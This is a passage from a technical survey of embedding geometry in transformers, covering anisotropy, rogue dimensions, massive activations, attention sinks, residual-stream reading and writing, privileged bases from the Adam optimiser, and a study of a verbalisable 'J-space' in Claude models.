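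Massive activations differ from rogue dimensions. In the 128-token passages that Timkey and van Schijndel used, only about one random pair in 16,384 consists of two first tokens, so a value that is huge only at the first token cannot produce a high average cosine. Sun and colleagues also found that, in two LLaMA2 models, none of the coordinates that are large across many tokens had massive activations. Like massive activations, rogue dimensions may act partly as constants, but this has to be tested separately.

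Massive activations help create attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of what they mean. A sink adds nearly the same vector at every later position. Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with extra parameters that could supply this vector directly. It performed as well as the ordinary version and developed no massive activations. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) removed the sink in Llama-3-8B by fixing the values of three coordinates, but found that GPT-2 and Pythia, which normalise their vectors differently, produce sinks by another mechanism.

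These values can also distort other geometric measures. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment on LLaMA3 8B that prevented the massive activations from forming by removing one feed-forward output at the first token. This stopped the attention sinks and kept the entropy of the text's vectors, a measure of how evenly they spread over directions, at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, whereas it otherwise fell to 0.02. A single token can therefore make the representation of a whole text appear to collapse.

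Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied last-layer coordinates that have extreme values for at least half of all inputs, a closer counterpart to rogue dimensions. They found between 4 and 38 of these in each of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Setting them to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, however, removing the extreme coordinates lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

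In most of the models, these coordinates raise the scores of frequent tokens such as "the" and "a". With only its 36 extreme coordinates left, Pythia-12B predicted 195 different tokens, compared with 7,504 for the full model. Raising the scores of frequent tokens helps prediction but has little to do with whether two words mean similar things, so standardisation is reasonable for comparing meanings, and the human ratings support it. It is less suitable for judging whether the model treats two inputs alike, because it gives every coordinate the same weight regardless of its effect on the output.

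### Two comparisons of measures from 2026

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* shows how a few directions of large variance can mislead researchers. The study tested 21 models with four measures of how much a model shares representations between languages. One measure keeps only the principal components that account for 98% of the variance. It then fits a statistical distribution to each language and counts the tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own language's.

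In every model with a high mixture score, two components were enough to reach 98% at the layer where the score peaked. Probes identified the language with about chance accuracy from those two components, but with 96 to 99% accuracy from the discarded directions. The languages looked mixed because the method had discarded the directions that separate them.

The mixture score also missed sharing between languages where the variance was spread widely. XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, scored 0.03, the same as OPT-6.7B, whose training text was mostly English. But after further training on English examples alone, XGLM averaged 0.55 on tasks in other languages, compared with 0.41 for OPT. The two models did differ on a measure of how often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages, with XGLM scoring 0.44 and OPT 0.15.

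Across the 21 models, this neighbour-based measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance in other languages, compared with 0.52 for the mixture score. It was also the only one of the four whose relationship with performance remained significant within model families. The models come from only five families, so it may not be the best measure for other families.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among sentences in two languages, had a correlation of only 0.14. The paper also attributes this to anisotropy, but the evidence is weaker. CKA subtracts the mean, so an offset shared by all the vectors cannot inflate it, although a direction with large variance still could.

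*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compares 19 measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, using seven datasets with human labels, to find when another measure works better than cosine. One alternative replaces each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector. For (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1), the cosine is 0.9996, but the correlation between their ranks is only 0.2, because ranking records that the first coordinate is the largest but discards how much larger it is.

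In ten of the models, no coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, and the best alternative improved the rank correlation with human labels by only 0.001 on average. The average improvement in the other nine was 0.055. GPT-2 had 41% of its variance in one coordinate and improved the most, by 0.148. Across all 19 models, the improvement tended to be larger when the largest coordinate held more of the variance (rank correlation 0.86).

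Parupudi then removed the ten leading principal components from the nine models with dominant coordinates. The average correlation between cosine and the human labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%, so the leading components were responsible for most of the advantage. Cosine still did much worse on these models than on the other ten, where its correlation averaged 0.602, so dominant directions explain only part of the gap.

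The same data show why a high average cosine between random pairs is a poor warning sign that cosine similarity is unreliable. The average was higher in E5-large, a model trained to compare sentences, than in Qwen2.5-7B (0.70 against 0.57), yet the alternatives to cosine brought no useful gain in E5-large and added 0.067 in Qwen2.5-7B. The largest coordinate held only 0.2% of the variance in E5-large, but 15% in Qwen2.5-7B. An offset shared by all vectors can raise every cosine without spoiling the comparison between pairs, whereas a coordinate with very high variance can determine which pairs look alike.

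## Why anisotropy arises and whether it does harm

Vectors can be anisotropic because they share an offset from the origin or because they spread further in some directions than in others, and either can occur without the other. Most proposed causes concern the offset, but much of the dispute about whether anisotropy is harmful concerns the spread, so the two need to be measured separately.

### Offset and spread

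As derived earlier, the average cosine of a large set of vectors scaled to length 1 is almost exactly the squared length of their mean. It therefore measures only the cloud's offset from the origin, not its shape around the mean.

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2022) introduced a measure of spread in *IsoScore*. It uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_d along the principal components after centring, and their procedure simplifies to

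IsoScore = [(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² − 1] / (d − 1).

The score is 1 if all the variances are equal and 0 if the points vary along only one direction.

Suppose two equally large clusters in 100 dimensions are centred 10 units either side of the origin along the first axis, and each has variance 1 in every direction. Two vectors have a cosine of about 0.5 if they come from the same cluster and about −0.5 if they come from different clusters, so the average is 0, as it would be for random directions. But the overall variance is 101 along the first axis and 1 along each of the others, which gives an IsoScore of only 0.03. Moving every point 100 units along the second axis raises the average cosine to 0.98 but leaves the IsoScore unchanged.

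The vectors in this example are spread perfectly evenly within each cluster, but not across the whole cloud. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, argue that real models have a similar structure. They found that contextual vectors form separate clusters, and that cosines are close to 0 after subtracting each cluster's mean. This explains how the average cosine across all vectors can be high even though directions vary within each cluster. But subtracting a mean almost guarantees an average cosine near 0, so the cosines alone do not show that vectors are evenly spread within each cluster.

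### Rare tokens and the softmax

The earliest of the main explanations concerns the embedding table, which many models use both to look up input tokens and to compute the output logits (called weight tying). Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, trained a transformer to translate English into German and found that almost all pairs of embeddings in its table had a positive cosine similarity, whereas word2vec embeddings and the output weights of an image classifier were spread around the origin.

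Their explanation follows from the training loss. Let h be the model's final vector, or hidden state, at some position, let w be the embedding of a token, and let y be the embedding of the correct next token, the target. The loss is

L = −ln p_y = −h · y + ln Σ_v exp(h · v),

where the sum runs over the embeddings v of the whole vocabulary. Differentiating with respect to w gives p_w h for a token that is not the target and (p_w − 1)h for the target. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes w by

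−η p_w h if the token is not the target, and +η(1 − p_w)h if it is.

Suppose the model gives a token probability 0.001 at two positions, where the hidden states are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the token isn't the target at either. A gradient step with learning rate η then moves the token's output embedding by −0.001η(6, 0). The components that differ between the hidden states cancel, and the component they share adds up. Other tokens that are rarely the target move in the same direction, so their embeddings become more similar.

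The push weakens during training. If all hidden states have the same component along the shared direction, a token's net movement along it is proportional to the token's frequency minus the average probability the model assigns to it. An untrained model gives each of V tokens a probability of about 1/V. With V = 50,000 and frequencies that follow Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common token is 1/r as frequent as the most common one, about 91% of tokens have frequencies below 1/V. These tokens first move against the shared direction, and the movement fades as their predicted probabilities fall to their true frequencies.

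Gao and colleagues also prove that the embedding of a token that never occurs grows without limit if some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state. They argue that layer normalisation makes such a direction nearly certain to exist. It produces hidden states with coordinates hᵢ = gᵢzᵢ + bᵢ, where the zᵢ add up to 0 and the scales gᵢ and offsets bᵢ are learned. Every hidden state then has the same dot product, Σbᵢ/gᵢ, with the vector (1/g₁, …, 1/g_d). This constant is almost never 0, so either this vector or its opposite has a negative dot product with every hidden state.

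This condition does not explain much, because hidden states could satisfy it while being spread almost evenly around the origin. For example, if every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.01, each hidden state has a cosine of only 0.01 with the shared direction. The proof also does not cover Llama models, because their normalisation has neither the subtraction nor the offsets.

The derivation also implies that plain gradient descent cannot move the mean of the output embeddings. The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so the gradients for all the tokens add up to zero, and the large movements of a few common tokens balance the small opposite movements of many rare ones. Gao and colleagues trained their translation models with Adam, which divides each coordinate's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. This enlarges the small updates to rare tokens and breaks the balance, so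 the choice of optimiser probably matters as well as token frequency.

### Attention and the evidence from speech and images

Models without a large vocabulary are also anisotropic, which suggests that rare tokens are not the whole explanation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, measured average cosines in models that read characters or bytes, including ByT5 and CANINE. All had clearly raised cosines in at least one layer, and the models that both read and predict characters or bytes seemed to have the highest. The test is imperfect because characters also differ in frequency and two of the models still predict words or word fragments.

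The speech and image models give better evidence. In the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most image transformers also had high values in some layers, while four of the five convolutional image networks used for comparison were close to isotropic. Two image models are exceptions to Godey and colleagues' conclusion that anisotropy is inherent to transformers. MiT was isotropic, and so was CvT, which they count as a convolutional network although it is a transformer with added convolutions.

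They also tested whether the average cosine of a layer rises with the length of its mean vector, as a shared offset would suggest. For images, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, found this relationship in some convolutional networks but not in transformers, while the 2024 version reports roughly the reverse. Vector lengths change between layers, so the length of the mean can rise while the average cosine falls. After vectors are scaled to length 1, a high average cosine always implies a shared offset, so a missing correlation is not evidence of another kind of anisotropy.

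Godey and colleagues propose that the offset helps attention focus on a few tokens. Attention computes a query and a key from the vector at each position. A query's score for a key is their dot product divided by a constant, and a softmax turns each query's scores into weights. They added a common vector to the inputs of an untrained BERT layer. Short vectors had little effect, but as the vector grew longer, the weights concentrated more on a few positions. They then examined checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of BERT models saved during training. As training proceeded, attention grew sharper, and the average query and average key came to point in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones.

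Alignment of the averages cannot itself sharpen attention. Write each query and key as an average plus a deviation, q = q̄ + q′ and k = k̄ + k′. Then

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′.

For a given query, the first two terms are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax. For example, scores of 52, 51 and 50 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. An offset can therefore sharpen attention only through q̄ · k′, which favours the same keys for every query. This term can account for the result in the untrained layer, and its effect resembles the attention sinks described earlier. It remains unclear whether trained models acquire an offset because it sharpens attention. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they have not shown that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

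In *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) dispute the general claim that transformers are inherently anisotropic. They report that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, and they trace this to the final layer normalisation, which training adjusts to favour isotropy. Pythia models use attention and learn from ordinary text with many rare tokens, so these two conditions are not enough to make a model's final vectors anisotropic. The finding is compatible with the high average cosine mentioned earlier for the layers before the last in a Pythia model, because a final normalisation can remove an offset that those layers still have.

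### Directions that training amplifies

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that representations spread unevenly because training strengthens the directions along which the data already vary most. They first measured how far each token's input embedding was, on average, from its own mean position across checkpoints, excluding the start of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, which predict text from left to right, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so frequent tokens tended to move less. In EuroBERT, which fills in masked words, the correlation was about −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger.

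Bernas and colleagues treat EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same effect and suggest that its masking objective and balanced multilingual data may explain the weakness. However, a correlation of 0.1 has the wrong sign, even if the extreme distances in the larger model moved slightly in the expected direction. It is also uncertain whether these measurements support the theory. The theory assumes that the vectors of frequent tokens stay close to a centre, but the measurements show this only for input embeddings during training. The vectors of frequent words can vary more across contexts than those of rare words, as the earlier comparison of "once" and "winked" in BERT showed.

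In this theory, the vectors near a given point lie on a manifold, a surface that looks flat close up. Close to the point, a vector's displacement lies mostly in the tangent plane, the flat surface that touches the manifold there. On the curve y = x², for example, the point at x = 0.1 is only 0.01 from the tangent at the origin. In general, a point displaced by t along the tangent plane lies a distance of order t² from the plane. The gradient of a weight matrix multiplies each input vector by an error signal, so directions in which the inputs are small receive small updates. Later layers then rely more on the tangent directions, which produces larger gradients along them. The derivation gives only upper limits on the updates along the tangent plane and away from it, so the tangent updates could still be small if the error signals cancelled.

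Bernas and colleagues tested the prediction on ten models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They used the leading principal components of a model's early activations around chosen tokens to approximate the tangent directions. They then measured the ratio of the gradient's squared size along these directions to its squared size along an equal number of perpendicular directions. At the input of EuroBERT-610m's first layer, the ratio was 10.7 early in training and 9.3 late. At the last layer, it fell from 20.6 to 1.6. They also used twenty random sets of perpendicular directions as a control, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048, which many of the early results reached.

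The control matches the number of directions but not how much the activations vary along them, so variance alone might explain the result. The tested gradient is a sum of error signals, each multiplied by a centred activation vector. Even if the error signals were random, the expected squared gradient along a direction would be proportional to the variance of the activations in that direction. Principal components are the directions of greatest variance, so the gradient should be larger along them than along the control directions, whatever the model is learning. Shuffling the error signals between tokens would show how much of the ratio is due to variance alone.

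Bernas and colleagues also removed the tangent directions from the gradients and recalculated an adapted IsoScore. At the first layer of SmolLM2-1.7B early in training, the score rose by 43.7%, but it fell by 0.2% when they removed perpendicular directions instead. The same objection applies, since removing the largest directions usually makes what remains more even. At the last layers of two Pythia models late in training, removing the tangent directions slightly lowered the score. The paper therefore supports a link between activation variance and gradient size, but does not show that this link produces the anisotropy of finished models.

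### Whether correction helps

Adding the same vector c to every output embedding does not change a model's predictions. For a hidden state h, it adds the same amount, h · c, to every logit, and the softmax cancels it. Only the differences between embeddings affect the predictions, which undercuts the argument of Gao and colleagues that confining embeddings to a narrow cone limits what a model can express.

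In their experiments, correction nevertheless helped. They added the average cosine similarity between embeddings to the training loss as a penalty. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, an LSTM's perplexity fell from 65.8 to 64.1. For English-to-German translation, the base transformer's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 27.30 to 28.38, and a larger transformer's rose by 0.54 points. Since an offset at the output is harmless, the benefit may come from the embeddings' other role as inputs, or from the penalty acting as a general regulariser. In *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* (2020), Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved that the embeddings can still degenerate under certain conditions despite the penalty, which is unsurprising because the penalty depends only on their average direction.

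*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) claims that anisotropic token representations cause language models to produce degenerate text. The study trained models to have more isotropic representations and introduced a new method of choosing the next token. The resulting text did better in human and automatic evaluations, but an improvement from both changes together doesn't show how much anisotropy contributed to the problem.

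Correcting anisotropy has a clearer purpose when researchers compare vectors directly. In *All-but-the-Top* (2018), Mu, Bhat and Viswanath subtracted the mean from static word vectors and then removed a few leading principal components, which improved the vectors on tests of word similarity. Parupudi's more recent results suggest that correction also helps with sentence vectors. *All-but-the-Top* assumes that the leading components carry little of interest. That would be wrong in the example of two clusters, where only the first component separates the clusters and removing it would merge them.

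Whitening is a gentler correction that rescales every principal component to variance 1. It raises the IsoScore to 1 without discarding anything, but it has a cost, which the silhouette score measures. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b the average distance to points in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

For the two clusters it is about 0.42. After whitening it falls to 0.01, because the 99 directions that do not distinguish the clusters now count as much as the one that does.

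Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that this conflict is general and that a high IsoScore imposes requirements at odds with both well-separated clusters and the objectives of linear classifiers. The conflict with clusters holds most clearly when there are few of them. The centres of k clusters differ along at most k − 1 directions, so separating a handful of them in hundreds of dimensions makes the spread uneven, whereas a very large number of centres could be evenly spread. For linear classifiers, any two groups that are separable before whitening remain separable afterwards, because whitening can be undone. The conflict therefore concerns how easily training finds a good classifier and how wide its margin is, rather than whether one exists.

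Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, tested the effect of spread by adjusting it during training. Their method, I-STAR, adds a penalty based on IsoScore to the loss. The ordinary score is unreliable for small training batches. With 700 vectors in 768 dimensions, even a perfectly isotropic cloud would score only about 0.48, because so few points cannot fill the space evenly. I-STAR therefore combines each batch's covariance with one estimated from 250,000 points. Without this step, performance could drop by up to about 6%.

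According to Bernas and colleagues' summary of the results, keeping or increasing anisotropy improved performance on downstream tasks in many settings. The clustering argument predicts this for tasks with few classes. The finding is also compatible with the gains Gao and colleagues reported, because their penalty reduces the offset of the embedding table, while I-STAR changes the spread of vectors from all the hidden layers.

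## The residual stream as a shared vector space

The measurements so far compare whole vectors, whereas Elhage and colleagues (2021) treated the vector at each position as a sum of contributions. Whether a later layer can read a given contribution depends on the model's weights, in particular on the angle between the direction in which one layer writes and the direction in which the later one reads. They also argued that the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, which is hard to reconcile with the rogue dimensions that researchers find in trained models.

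### Reading and writing

Without normalisation, the layer-by-layer updates described earlier add up to

x_L = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L),

where x₀ is the input embedding and a_l and m_l are the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network in layer l. The stream does no processing of its own, and every layer receives the sum of everything before it. Elhage and colleagues therefore call it a communication channel. They avoid the word "embedding" because they believe the stream at one token often holds information about other tokens too. If so, a low cosine between two occurrences of "bank" could reflect what attention has copied from neighbouring words as much as a difference in the meaning of "bank".

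A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by an input matrix W_I, and writes by multiplying its internal activations by an output matrix W_O and adding the result. Suppose layer 1 has activations s and layer 2 reads the stream afterwards. With superscripts for layer numbers, layer 2 receives

W_I²(x₀ + W_O¹s) = W_I²x₀ + (W_I²W_O¹)s.

The product W_I²W_O¹ acts like a direct connection between the two layers, and Elhage and colleagues call its entries virtual weights. If layer 1 writes a number along (1, 0, 0) and layer 2 reads along (0.6, 0.8, 0), the virtual weight is the dot product, 0.6. If layer 2 reads along (0, 0, 1), the weight is 0 and the number has no direct effect on layer 2. The same kind of product links layers that are far apart, because the layers between them only add to the stream.

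Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs separately. At position i, a head adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention from position i to position j. The attention weights determine where information comes from, and the product W_O W_V determines what the head copies and where it puts it. W_V reduces the vector to a much smaller number of dimensions, often 64 or 128, and W_O maps the result back into the stream. A head with 128 dimensions therefore copies information from a subspace of at most 128 dimensions and writes to another of at most that size. Two heads do not interact if one writes only to directions that the other ignores.

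Information stays in the residual stream until a layer deletes it. If the stream contains 3u, where u is a unit vector, a later component can delete it by reading the coefficient 3 and writing −3u. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in some feed-forward neurons, whose input and output weights had a very negative cosine similarity, and in some attention heads, which attended mainly to the current token and wrote roughly the negative of what they read. These components may delete information only in certain contexts.

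Deletion would be useful because dimensions are scarce. A stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 32 mutually perpendicular subspaces of 128 dimensions, but a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. Each feed-forward layer also typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 layers with a total of 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream, and just as many neurons have yet to read from it. Their signals must overlap, which leads to superposition.

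### What the small models showed

Elhage and colleagues applied this framework to transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks. In a one-layer model, multiplying out the matrices splits the logits into a direct path from the current token and one term for each head. The head terms describe three-token patterns with a gap, such as "keep … in mind". In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, according to a measure based on eigenvalues, meaning that attending to a token raised the probability of that token or similar ones.

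The decomposition also explains some mistakes. Separate matrices determine where a head attends and what it copies, so the head cannot freely represent combinations of three tokens. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

Two-layer models can combine heads. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, and later A again. A first-layer head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the stream at B records that A came before. A second-layer head at the later A builds a query that matches this record, attends to B and raises the probability of B as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call the second head an induction head. They looked for such pairs by measuring how strongly the second head's keys draw on what the first head writes:

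‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖).

Here W_OV = W_O W_V belongs to the first head, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K combines the query and key matrices of the second, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices.

The proposed mechanism predicts that induction heads should work even on meaningless text. Elhage and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of tokens three times in a row, and the heads attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token. A software bug had caused errors in their diagram of the connections between heads. The corrected diagram shows that two induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to several recent tokens, but the link to the previous-token head is still there, so the main explanation still holds.

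Feed-forward networks remained largely unexplained. They contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and a single matrix cannot describe a path through them because their activation function is non-linear. Virtual weights can show what reaches a neuron and where its output goes, but this helps only if researchers can work out what the neuron represents. Elhage and colleagues had little success with that. Because many attention heads also interact with feed-forward layers, the team estimated that studying attention alone could explain less than a third of a standard model's parameters.

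### How much freedom there is in the choice of coordinates

Suppose a transformer has no normalisation, and we replace every stream vector x by Mx, where M is an invertible matrix. We also replace the embedding and every output matrix W_O by their products with M, and every input matrix W_I by W_I M⁻¹. Each layer then reads

W_I M⁻¹Mx = W_I x,

exactly as before. With the same correction to the unembedding, every output of the model stays the same.

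The cosines can change completely. The matrix M = diag(10, 1) multiplies the first coordinate by 10, so it maps (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (10, 1) and (10, −1) and raises their cosine from 0 to 0.98. An invertible matrix can map any two vectors on different lines through the origin to any other such pair. Two models with identical behaviour could therefore have almost any cosine for the same pair of tokens, and we could learn nothing about how either model works from the cosine alone.

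Normalisation removes most of this freedom. RMSNorm, a common version, rescales x to length √d, giving √d x/‖x‖. After the change of coordinates it gives √d Mx/‖Mx‖, which the corrected input matrix turns into √d W_I x/‖Mx‖. This matches the original value, √d W_I x/‖x‖, only if M preserves the length of every vector. The weights can absorb a constant factor, so M may also scale all vectors equally. The matrix diag(10, 1) does not qualify because it makes (1, 0) ten times longer and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. The only matrices allowed are rotations and reflections, with or without uniform scaling, and these all preserve cosines. The original layer normalisation also subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, so unless neighbouring weights absorb that step, M must also preserve the direction (1, 1, …, 1).

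Most normalisation layers then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. With gains of 10 and 1, the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1) rises from 0 to 0.98. A model with both gains equal to 1 could compute the same function by putting the factor of 10 into the next input matrix, and the cosine would then stay at 0. Measuring the cosine before the gains is the better default because the result doesn't depend on how the scaling is split between gains and weights, which is arbitrary. This measurement can still mislead about what the next layer distinguishes. In both models, the two vectors are orthogonal before the gains but nearly parallel after the tenfold scaling.

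Rotations preserve lengths, cosines and the variances of principal components, and therefore IsoScore, but they can change anything that treats coordinates separately, such as standardisation, ranks within a vector or the number of rogue dimensions. For example, a random rotation would spread the mean of 180 in XLNet's rogue dimension over all 768 coordinates, at about 6.5 each. The rogue dimension would disappear while every cosine stayed the same. A shared offset in any direction would explain the high average cosine, but the architecture gives no strong reason why this one lies along a coordinate axis.

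### Why trained models have special coordinates

Tim Dettmers had reported that some coordinates in large transformers have values up to 20 times larger than any others. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated why, and found similar outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. If the model represented its features in random directions, each feature would contribute only about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its size to any one coordinate.

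To avoid relying on a threshold, they measured kurtosis across the coordinates of each token's vector. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. Randomly oriented features produce roughly normal values, with a kurtosis of about 3. If 1,279 coordinates follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and the last is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. The model's values were far above 3, and a random rotation of the same vectors reduced them to almost exactly 3. A high kurtosis shows that the model has a privileged basis, meaning that the axes are special. A kurtosis of 3 does not rule this out, because features aligned with the axes could themselves have normally distributed values.

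Because layer normalisation treats the coordinates separately, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested whether it causes the outliers. They trained a model whose normalisation did not subtract the mean and used one gain for all coordinates. The model performed as well as the original, and its outliers were at least as pronounced.

Another hypothesis was that special coordinates arise from the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might favour keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. The researchers tested this by rotating the weights of the trained model. The loss rose by less than it varied between training runs with different random starting values. They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, one with the same rotation everywhere and the other with a different rotation for every read and write. Both reached about the same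 loss as the ordinary model, so good performance does not require special coordinates.

In both models, the kurtosis of the stream itself was close to 3. In the model with a single rotation, the outliers reappeared after the rotation, in the coordinates in which the layers computed. In the model with many rotations, only slight traces of them appeared in the layers' coordinates. The outliers therefore seem to build up when many layers compute in the same coordinates.

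That left the Adam optimiser as the most likely cause. Because Adam scales each parameter's step separately, its path depends on the choice of axes. For a gradient of (0.8, 0.6), its first step points along (1, 1), about 8 degrees away from the gradient. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (1, 0), the step points along the gradient. Plain gradient descent follows the gradient in both cases. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah reached this explanation by elimination and called it provisional.

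Caples and Neuhaus report a more direct test in a LessWrong post. They reproduced the outliers in a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, and the privileged basis disappeared when they replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent. This supports the explanation, although one small model does not show that Adam is the only cause in large ones.

Smooth change from layer to layer is weaker evidence that a coordinate is special. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found strong continuity in the values of single coordinates across layers, which they considered notable because the architecture does not privilege the axes. But each layer adds to what is already in the stream, so a vector's value along any fixed direction should tend to persist. A natural control would be to test whether single coordinates show more continuity than random directions.

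The freedom to rotate also affects comparisons between models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports that the streams of independently trained transformers differ by an almost uniformly random rotation. McCann fitted one such rotation to a batch of vectors and used it to transfer steering vectors (directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its stream) from one model to another without retraining. A completely random rotation would be surprising if Adam ties some directions to the axes, but a few dozen such directions might hardly affect a measurement of the whole rotation.

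### A shared set of directions for words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a part of the residual stream that many different processes use. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. The researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experience. They carried out the study at Anthropic, and most of their experiments used the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

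They began with the effect of the stream on words the model might produce. Let h_l(t) be the stream vector at position t in layer l. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each coordinate of an output changes when each coordinate of an input changes slightly. For each layer, they averaged the Jacobians from h_l(t) to the final vectors at the same and later positions, over 1,000 prompts:

J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t), with t′ ≥ t.

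The Jacobian lens multiplies J_l by the unembedding to give one vector v for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product v · h_l estimates how strongly the stream vector h_l promotes that token, at the current position or a later one, in an average context. The method includes the paths through feed-forward layers that virtual weights could not describe, but it is a linear approximation averaged over many contexts.

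The vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions, so these vectors can span the whole stream. Gurnee and colleagues defined the J-space more narrowly, as all points that combine a few of the vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative coefficients. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane span the plane, but nonnegative combinations that use only one direction at a time form just three rays. The J-space is likewise a union of many thin cones. In the layers studied, it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the stream.

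Their main intervention exchanged two concepts. Put the vectors for tokens s and t side by side in a matrix V, and let c be the two coefficients that best reproduce h from them. The intervention replaces h with

h + V(c′ − c),

where c′ contains the same two coefficients in reverse order. If V's columns are perpendicular and of length 1, and the coefficients for "spider" and "ant" are 3 and 0.5, they become 0.5 and 3 while the rest of h stays the same.

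Reading and exchanging concepts make different assumptions about the geometry. If we replace h by Mh and correct the weights, the lens vectors change to compensate, so the reading v · h stays the same for any invertible M. Exchanging concepts involves adding v to h, which assumes that the model writes a concept along the same direction from which the lens reads it. A general M can make these two directions differ, but normalisation allows only rotations and uniform changes of scale, which keep them aligned.

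Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model predicted 8. Swapping the vectors for "spider" and "ant", neither of which appears in the prompt, changed the prediction to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of answers, which suggests that the model computes the two in separate steps, rather than the vector for "spider" already containing part of the answer "8".

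Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether other parts of the stream worked as well. Without using the lens, they averaged the model's vectors for each concept over suitable prompts, then split each average into a J-space component and a remainder. The table shows how often swapping each part had the intended effect. In the naming task, the model selects an item, such as a sport, and then names it. A swap succeeds if the new item is among the five most likely outputs. In the two-step task, the new answer must be the most likely output.

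| Part exchanged | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two tokens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7% of a concept's variance in the naming task and about 10 to 15% in the two-step task. When Gurnee and colleagues prevented the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to 0% in the naming task and 6% in the two-step task. As with rogue dimensions, a component's share of variance was a poor guide to its effect on the output.

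Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a French-language author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens could detect "Spanish" in every version of the task, so detecting it in a task did not show that the model was using it for that task.

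They also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. The most extensive version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice tests. Anthropic's summary for general readers describes the model as having lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". This overstates the results, because the model did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly.

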